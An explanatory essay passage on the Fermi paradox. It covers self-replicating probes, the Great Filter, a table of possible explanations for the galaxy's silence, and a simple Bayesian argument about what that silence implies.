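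In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that humans were the only technological civilization in the galaxy because there were no self-copying probes here. Such a probe would need only about 37 doublings to produce one for each of 100 billion stars. Travel would take longer than copying, but even at 1% of the speed of light, a probe could cross the Milky Way in about 10 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. If an older civilization had launched a single successful probe, its copies should have reached us by now.

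Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that sensible civilizations would not build self-copying probes, because unlimited copying could eventually consume the galaxy. They also thought violent civilizations would destroy themselves soon after inventing powerful enough weapons, leaving peaceful ones to settle the galaxy. But they recognized that almost every state and individual would have to refrain from building the probes. A single exception might be enough to fill the galaxy with them.

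Other writers also disagree about what selection favours. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) proposes that societies evolve to cooperate. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson expects colonists who copy themselves to outnumber those who choose not to. Both could be right, because powerful weapons might eliminate violent civilizations before they leave their home planets, and competition might favour the fastest settlers afterwards.

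The silence has several possible explanations, with very different implications for the danger of growth.

| Possible explanation | Why we would see nothing | What it would imply about growth |
|---|---|---|
| There are no other civilizations nearby | Nobody is there | Nothing |
| Civilizations stop growing or limit their probes | Their activity is too small to notice | Growth can stop without catastrophe |
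| Civilizations destroy themselves early | They disappear before they spread | It depends on what destroyed them |
| Expansion hasn't reached us | Its light hasn't arrived yet | Long expansion is possible |
| Fast settlers have passed by | They left little behind | Expansion can spare those in its path |
| Civilizations hide or kill one another | The survivors stay quiet | Growth or fear may be deadly |

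Our survival is some evidence against the most lethal version of the last explanation, in which self-copying probes hunt down civilizations. In 2013 Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued that even probes that copied themselves slowly would very likely have reached and destroyed us already. Rare attackers that respond only to radio signals are harder to rule out, because humans have been sending them for only a short time.

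Silence favours one explanation over another only if the first explanation makes silence more likely. Suppose we start by giving a 20% chance to each of four explanations that predict silence, and 20% to the idea that visible, expanding civilizations have long been common nearby. If there is only a 1% chance of silence under this last idea, seeing nothing lowers the idea's probability to about 0.25%. Each of the other four rises to about 25%, so we still have no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

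Our survival is also weaker evidence than it seems, because only survivors can look for aliens. If expanding civilizations killed everyone on every planet they reached, any remaining astronomers would live on planets not yet reached. If the expansion was fast enough, many of those astronomers would see no sign of aliens, just as if they were alone in the galaxy.
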